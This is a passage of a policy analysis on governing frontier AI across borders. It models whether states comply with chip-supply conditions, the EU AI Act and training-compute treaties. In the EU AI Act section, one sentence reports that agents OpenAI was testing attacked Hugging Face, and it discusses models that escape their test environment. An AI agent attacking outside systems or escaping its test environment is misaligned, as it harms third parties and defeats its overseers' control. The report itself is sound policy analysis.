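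Cebul and colleagues tested part of the argument on 1,028 Americans in 2018. The participants read about an imagined dispute in which China demanded recognition of its claim to some islands. Some read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others that it was the weaker. Some also read that China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam, and others that it had broken the bargain by making further demands. Greater power made China's threats more believable and its assurances less believable, while a record of restraint made its assurances more believable.

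The finding suggests that a country with a near-monopoly on chips needs a reputation for restraint more than a weaker supplier would, although ordinary Americans' reactions to a story are weak evidence of how a foreign government would react. FATF has something like that reputation because it regularly removes countries from the grey list once they finish their action plans.

### Who must agree to withhold chips

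The United States could stop most sales of finished AI chips by itself, since it has authority over four of the five large designers. To stop an outsider from making its own chips, it would also need allies to block sales of ASML's machines from the Netherlands, high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, and other essential equipment from Japan. The United States has a legal claim over some of these goods, but using it against an ally's wishes damages the alliance.

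If a penalty needs three governments and each has an independent 80 percent chance of taking part, the chance that all three do is $0.8^3$, or about 51 percent. In practice the decisions are linked, because the US government presses the others and none wants its companies to be the only ones losing sales.

The best evidence is how US allies responded after 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. No ally announced matching rules that day. Japan began restricting exports of 23 kinds of chip-making equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands, which had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, began restricting more of the company's machines that September. Neither country's rules named China.

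Three governments at the hub did act together, at a cost to their own companies, which the Kerry Amendment never achieved. But the allies took nine to eleven months to follow, and Chinese factories could stock up meanwhile. The three governments were also all worried about China's military strength, and they might find it harder to unite against a friendly country that had only refused to test its AI models.

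### What access to chips has depended on

A club that wants to enforce safety rules with chips would have to supply chips to countries that follow the rules and withhold them from countries that don't. American chip policy has changed several times since 2022, but it has not yet made supply depend on whether a country follows safety rules.

The nearest thing to a worldwide system was the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries faced limits on how many they could buy. The first group included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, so the grouping did not closely follow existing alliances.

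A government in the middle group could obtain a higher limit by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States, and companies could qualify for more chips by meeting security standards. This came closer than any other American policy to a club that rewards compliance. However, the conditions mainly protected chips and models from theft and diversion, and a country did not move up a group by requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

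The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. If a government had begun changing its laws to earn a higher limit, that limit would no longer have existed. The government might have welcomed getting chips on easier terms, but it would also have learned not to act quickly the next time the United States made such an offer.

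Policy towards China was no steadier. In April 2025 the administration required licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier controls, and in July it said it would grant them. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department followed in January 2026 with a licensing rule that set conditions on, among other things, military use and the supply left for American buyers. The United States did not require China to adopt a safety rule for frontier models in return.

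Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is the closest existing thing to a club of chip suppliers. Its declaration calls for cooperation on secure supply chains, from minerals to computing power. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The group could one day agree on safety rules, since several members sit at important points in the supply chain. But it was founded to make its members less dependent on rivals, above all China.

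Access has therefore depended on alliance, security and money. Safety has mattered only indirectly, because protecting a data centre from thieves also keeps dangerous models from spreading. The following values are rough guesses, based on this record, for a country that openly refuses a safety rule. They assume that the club has agreed on the rule and made loss of access to chips the penalty.

| Outsider | $q$, the chance of a cut for refusing | $a$, the chance of a cut despite complying |
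|---|---|---|
| Close ally that supplies part of the chain | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 |
| Friendly or neutral country that buys chips | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| China | 0.5 or more for whatever access remains | About as high |

For a neutral country, take $q = 0.2$ and $a = 0.1$. An open refusal is easy to see, so let $p$ be 0.9. With $L = 10$, the incentive is $(0.18 - 0.1) \times 10 = 0.8$, too small to make a burdensome rule worth following. A written promise of supply could lower $a$, and a few consistent refusals to sell could raise $q$. If $a$ fell to 0.02 and $q$ rose to 0.6, the incentive would be 5.2 with the value of the chips unchanged.

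For China, the difference between $q$ and $a$ matters more than either value. If Chinese leaders expect the United States to restrict their chips regardless of what they do about safety, the threat gives them almost no reason to adopt a safety rule.

### Whether the hub binds itself

Outsiders are more likely to believe that a rule concerns safety if the hub's own companies have to follow it. American and British banks had to meet the same capital standard under the capital accord as everyone else's. The United States has been less reliable since then. Walter notes that it conspicuously failed to adopt the second Basel standards before 2009, although it had helped to negotiate them. By his count in May 2019, the United States had left about as many of the newer standards untouched as the emerging members had on average.

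The American government has so far preferred promises to law on AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The United States could hardly cut off a foreign government's chips for failing to require by law what American companies have only promised to do.

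A few days earlier, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

The published US and Chinese texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Each describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither contains a rule, an inspection or a penalty. The two governments also use different names for the subject. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, says that the two presidents agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still calls it AI.

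The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was a little more specific on 10 November, before another meeting between the presidents planned for Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that their interests would not always coincide. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

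An incident channel is still worth having, because a government that sees a strange cyberattack may otherwise mistake an accident for an act of war. It also requires much less trust than a common rule, since each side decides for itself what to report.

### Whether to include China

China is the outsider that a club can influence least by withholding chips, because it makes some of its own and the United States already restricts the rest. Chinese companies also led in open-weight models for most of 2026. If China stayed outside the club, its developers could release to everyone the abilities that members were trying to restrict. If Chinese factories made enough chips to export, China could also supply countries that the club had cut off.

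If China joined the club, it could help write the rule and would have some protection against other members changing it to suit themselves. It might value those benefits more than access to any particular chip. The Basel Committee remained productive after it admitted more members in 2009, publishing more standards a year than it had before the financial crisis, though the crisis itself had created much of the work.

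China used its place in the discussions on money market funds to oppose strict standards, and the result let everyone continue much as before. Membership also does not guarantee quick adoption. In Walter's 2019 count, China and Mexico were the slowest of the Basel Committee's members to start adopting the newer standards. AI matters more directly to military power than bank capital does, so each side would have stronger reasons to suspect the other of using inspections to spy.

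Export controls are the most awkward problem. A China that joined the club and followed its rules would expect to buy the same chips as other members, but the United States restricts those chips for military reasons that would remain under a safety rule. Keeping every restriction would give China nothing for complying, while lifting them all would mean giving up a policy that both American parties have supported.

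Pauly's first remedy offers a way between the two. The United States could say openly which chips it will never sell to China, and offer less powerful ones in return for safety commitments that inspectors can check. The H200 might have served this purpose, but Washington sold access to it for a share of the revenue instead, and it may be hard to add safety commitments to the terms later.

FATF's treatment of China suggests how such a bargain could begin. China first attended as an observer, then changed its laws, accepted an inspection and became a member while it still had known faults to correct. The present dialogue could serve as the observer stage if both governments agreed on what would come next. But in 2005 FATF could show China a published list of recommendations, and the United States has no comparable list for frontier AI that it has already made binding on its own companies.

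## Three AI rules put to the test

Proposals for governing AI across borders differ in what a state would lose by refusing. Some would cut off its access to chips, and others would shut its companies out of a market. A treaty that limits AI training binds the states that sign it, but a state that stays out loses little unless the signatories withhold something it needs.

Three countries can represent the main types of outsider. Uruguay is a small state without a chip industry, Saudi Arabia is a rich buyer of chips, and China has an AI industry of its own.

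### Chips in return for certified oversight

Trager and colleagues propose that states create an International AI Organization to write safety standards and certify the states that meet them. Each state would still regulate its own companies. To be certified, a state would have to put the standards into law and show that it can enforce them.

Under one proposal, a state would license every model trained with more than about $10^{24}$ FLOP, every company that uses more than some amount of compute for training, and every data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Data-centre operators would account for the chips they buy, report customers who train frontier models, and turn away developers without a licence.

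These example thresholds leave a gap. If an H100 performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, a data centre with 999 of them needs no licence but can reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 29 days. To make that take at least a year, states would have to license every site with more than about 80 chips.

Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and they could refuse to sell that state chips and models. Aviation already works in a similar way. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if the country does not meet the standards of the UN's aviation agency, and China and the European Union have related policies. But the AI import ban would be harder to enforce, because a car designed with an uncertified model can show no sign of it, whereas an airline has to land its planes where officials can see them.

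A broad import ban would also share the Kerry Amendment's weakness. If most Chinese manufacturers used Chinese models, the ban would cover most of China's exports, and members would probably be too afraid of the cost to enforce it. A ban on AI services alone would be easier to enforce but would cost China much less. Trager and colleagues think that trade law allows such bans if they do not discriminate arbitrarily. The United States could find it hard to argue that its ban meets this condition while its own companies have only made voluntary promises, although national security exceptions give governments some room.

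The design has a clever way of raising $q$, the chance that the club acts on a breach. A state could keep its own certificate only if its laws already contained the trade restrictions. Governments normally need political will to punish a breach, but under this clause they would need it to avoid punishing one. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that if one important market left, others could follow.

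Heim and colleagues describe a narrower "club approach", in which a state would get advanced chips only if it made its cloud companies oversee large customers. They concede that this could significantly harm the American chip industry and reduce the country's lead in technology. It would also work only while the United States and its partners make the best chips.

They also see a risk that efforts by India, Britain and Japan to build more computing capacity at home will reduce those countries' interest in common rules, although most of the new data centres would probably still need American chips.

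Uruguay would probably accept the chip rule. Few developers would move there to escape regulation, so $g$ is small. The proposed organization would also monitor companies for any state that asked, which keeps $c$ low. A club loses little by cutting off such a small customer but also has little reason to do so.

Saudi Arabia has more to gain by refusing, because it has the money and energy to host developers who dislike the rules elsewhere. Heim and colleagues compare this temptation to Ireland's use of low corporate taxes to attract multinationals. Saudi Arabia would also lose a great deal without American chips, but the companies that sell them would lobby against cutting off a good customer.

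China would probably refuse the inspection, because it could pass and still not get the chips. Trager and colleagues say certification would likely be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient, because exporters already apply other criteria.

Their partial reply is that China's own regulators would inspect Chinese laboratories, so foreign officials would learn fewer secrets. The organization could also reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Both measures would reduce $c$ for China but would not persuade it that the United States would sell it the chips.

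A seat might matter more to China than the supply of chips. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, want a system centred on the United Nations. They argue that technology controls have not stopped AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate. The first claim is more convincing for models than for chips, which China has found expensive to replace. (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-led the report, is also one of Trager's co-authors, so support for a UN-centred system and interest in certification can go together.)

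Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. They pointed out that 52 governments negotiated the 1944 convention on civil aviation in about a month. The summit took place in November 2023, but governments have not founded the organization.

### Safety duties as the price of the European market

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Foreign governments do not have to sign or change anything. The Act is therefore closer to the American accounting rules that Daimler-Benz adopted than to FATF's standards.

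Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. An open licence does not exempt a systemic-risk model, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

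These duties began in August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

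For a large company, the fine is a much smaller threat than losing the EU market. Suppose a developer has a turnover of 20 billion euros, a fifth of it from the EU. The largest possible fine is 600 million euros, while losing the market would cost it 4 billion in sales. A developer that gives away its model weights and earns almost nothing in Europe would lose very little if it lost the market, and the Commission may struggle to collect a fine from it.

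The Commission began in late August by sending formal requests for information to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a provider can be fined for a misleading answer, and that the Commission can test the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

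Chinese companies were among the recipients of requests, according to Arab 48, and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, and a request does not mean that a company has broken the law. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes how the Commission's AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These tools should raise $p$, but the threat to remove a model remains untested.

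Foreign developers' first public choice was whether to sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty, which lowers $c$. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines.

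Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, complaining that it restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the other chapters for "overreach", according to TechInformed. No large Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of signatories.

The signatures are a poor measure of compliance. A company that signed the code may not be complying with the Act, and Meta, which did not sign, may be, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies outside the code must show in some other way that they obey the Act. The signatures show that most of the leading American developers preferred cooperation to conflict, although the US administration accused the Commission of forcing them to sign. That accusation and the large number of European businesses that use American models could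 make the Commission more hesitant to withdraw one.

The rule is hard to apply to models that are not on sale. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, and some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Even if the courts agree with the official, the Commission would gain authority over such a model only after it escaped.

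Uruguay and Saudi Arabia have few developers that sell models in Europe, so the Act puts little burden on them. Their governments might copy it anyway. Trager and colleagues note that the EU's earlier privacy law influenced regulation in at least 120 countries. But copying the AI Act would change little in a country with no frontier developer to regulate.

Chinese companies are likely to split over whether to comply. Those that want European customers have reason to, but those that release their model weights for free risk little if they don't, because the Commission could do little more than ask websites in Europe to remove the files. The Chinese government need not change its own law in either case.

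Supporters of the Act can reply that it does not have to win over other governments, because so few companies supply the world's best models. Some duties would also protect people outside Europe. A developer cannot guard its weights against theft for Europeans alone, and it has little reason to repeat a safety test for each country. But it can more easily vary the safeguards that users see by country, or release its riskiest models only outside Europe.

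### A limit on training

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of any training above a set amount of compute. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and how the developer runs its organization. An international network of government AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

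Under their treaty, a developer that satisfied the auditors could continue. They also review stricter proposals. Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above $10^{23}$ FLOP and would prohibit training above $2.5 \times 10^{25}$. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would set a limit as low as $10^{21}$, which states would review in Geneva at least once a year. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposes a limit of $10^{25}$.

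A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous models but is much harder to enforce. The table shows how long it takes to reach each threshold with H100 chips at the speed assumed above.

| Threshold in FLOP | Who proposed or used it | With 8 chips | With 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | Miotti and Wasil | 4 days | 42 minutes |
| $10^{23}$ | Bilge, for the joint laboratory | 1 year | 3 days |
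| $10^{24}$ | Trager and colleagues | 10 years | 29 days |
| $10^{25}$ | PauseAI; the EU AI Act | 99 years | 10 months |
| $10^{26}$ | President Biden's executive order | 990 years | 8 years |

With a threshold of $10^{21}$, inspectors would have to worry about a single server in an office. Raising it to $10^{25}$ would let them concentrate on large data centres, but they would miss some very capable models. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Bilge's prohibition would have covered GPT-5 but not the similarly capable Kimi K2.5.

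The power to pause is also hard to use because the institutes need evidence that a risk is unacceptable. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Tests also cannot easily prove that a system is dangerous. A model that answers difficult questions about biology may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon, so the government of a paused developer could dispute the decision.

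Miotti and Wasil would avoid that dispute by making developers prove that their models are safe. But if no test can prove safety, a conditional pause could become a lasting ban. A government deciding whether to sign would have to include that possibility in $c$.

An order to pause also needs a government willing to enforce it. Signatories could influence a state outside the treaty by withholding chips, which would slow the training they wanted to prevent. As under the chip rule, they would be reluctant to lose sales, and a state would have much more to gain by refusing.

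Uruguay would give up almost nothing by signing because nobody there trains frontier models. Saudi Arabia could attract developers whom the treaty had stopped elsewhere, and its offer would become more valuable with each new signatory. China would give up part of its own industry and have to trust that American companies had stopped too. It would almost certainly refuse a limit that did not bind the United States.

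Supporters of a limit can reasonably reply that $g$ may be negative, because if frontier training could cause a disaster, the state that hosts it may be among the first victims. Suppose that continuing to train is worth 10 to a government but brings an expected loss of 12 from accidents at home. Then $g$ is $-2$, and the government has reason to stop even if nobody threatens it.

This works only if leaders believe in the danger. Even then, each side may worry that the other will train in secret and gain a military advantage. Monitoring would still be necessary, partly to reassure governments that wanted to comply.

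### The nine cases compared

The table gives rough judgements rather than measurements. For the probabilities $p$ and $q$, "low" means below 0.3 and "high" means above 0.7. The other terms are judged relative to the size of the country's AI sector. For the EU rule, they describe the country's developers, because the Act regulates companies.

| Rule and outsider | $r$ | $c$ | $g$ | $p$ | $q$ | $L$ | Likely result and main reason |
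|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rule: Uruguay | Low | Low | Low | High | Low | High | Complies, because others would do most of the monitoring |
| Chip rule: Saudi Arabia | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Low | High | Refuses, because the club wants to keep selling |
| Chip rule: China | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium to high | Medium | Refuses, because complying may not bring chips |
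| EU rule: Uruguay | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low | Complies, with little effect |
| EU rule: Saudi Arabia | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Mostly complies, since customers value the assurance |
| EU rule: China | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low to medium | Splits between companies that sell in Europe and those that release free weights |
| Training limit: Uruguay | None | Low | Low | High | Low | High | Complies, because it has nothing to stop |
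| Training limit: Saudi Arabia | None | Medium | High | Medium | Low | High | Refuses, because it could host displaced developers |
| Training limit: China | None | High | High | Medium | Medium to high | Medium | Refuses unless the United States accepts the same limit |

The least certain result is Saudi Arabia's response to the chip rule, because a change in American policy could reverse it.

### One case in numbers

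For Saudi Arabia under the chip rule, keep the earlier values for a neutral country, $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.2$, $a = 0.1$ and $L = 10$, and add $r = 1$, $c = 2$ and $g = 2$. All of them are illustrative. With $a$ as the chance of losing access despite complying, Saudi Arabia complies if

$$r + (p \cdot q - a) \cdot L > c + g$$

The left side is $1 + (0.18 - 0.1) \times 10 = 1.8$ and the right side is 4, so it refuses. Changing one term at a time shows what could reverse the result:

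| Term | Starting value | Value needed for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | 0.2 | More than 0.44 |
| $r$ | 1 | More than 3.2 |
| $L$ | 10 | More than 37.5 |
| $p$ | 0.9 | None; even certain detection is not enough |
| $a$ | 0.1 | None; even a perfect promise is not enough |
| $c$ | 2 | None; even free compliance is not enough |
| $g$ | 2 | None; even no gain from refusing is not enough |

The concentration of chip supply is not enough to make Saudi Arabia comply. Even if American dominance doubled Saudi Arabia's loss, $L$, to 20, the left side would rise only to 2.6. The club would do better to make its threat more believable. If Trager and colleagues' enforcement clause raised $q$ to 0.6, the left side would be 5.4 and Saudi Arabia would comply.

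Substitutes can also undo compliance. With $q$ still at 0.6, suppose China offers chips that reduce Saudi Arabia's loss from 10 to 5. The left side falls to $1 + (0.54 - 0.1) \times 5 = 3.2$, and Saudi Arabia refuses again. So the club has to keep watching what its rivals can export, even after an outsider has agreed to comply.

A third mistake is to count adopted laws as compliance. Trager and colleagues cite figures showing that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's forty Recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but they warn in a note that the effect on money laundering is hard to assess. The compliance ratings mostly cover laws and official powers, and FATF grades the effectiveness of those laws and powers separately.

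Saudi Arabia could likewise pass the law and not enforce it. Suppose this costs only 0.5, still earns the reward of 1 and preserves the gain of 2 from lax hosting. If inspectors have a 40 percent chance of discovering the deception, then with $q = 0.6$ and $L = 10$ the three choices are worth:

| Choice | Calculation | Value to Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse openly | $2 - 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 10$ | $-3.4$ |
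| Comply fully | $1 - 2 - 0.1 \times 10$ | $-2.0$ |
| Pass the law but not enforce it | $1 - 0.5 + 2 - 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 10$ | $0.1$ |

The threat is enough to make Saudi Arabia pass the law but not enforce it. Full compliance becomes its best choice only if inspectors would discover the deception more than 75 percent of the time. Trager and colleagues' proposal to have international staff monitor companies directly could help, but a state would have to invite those staff in. The club could make that invitation a condition of the certificate, at least for states that host large data centres.
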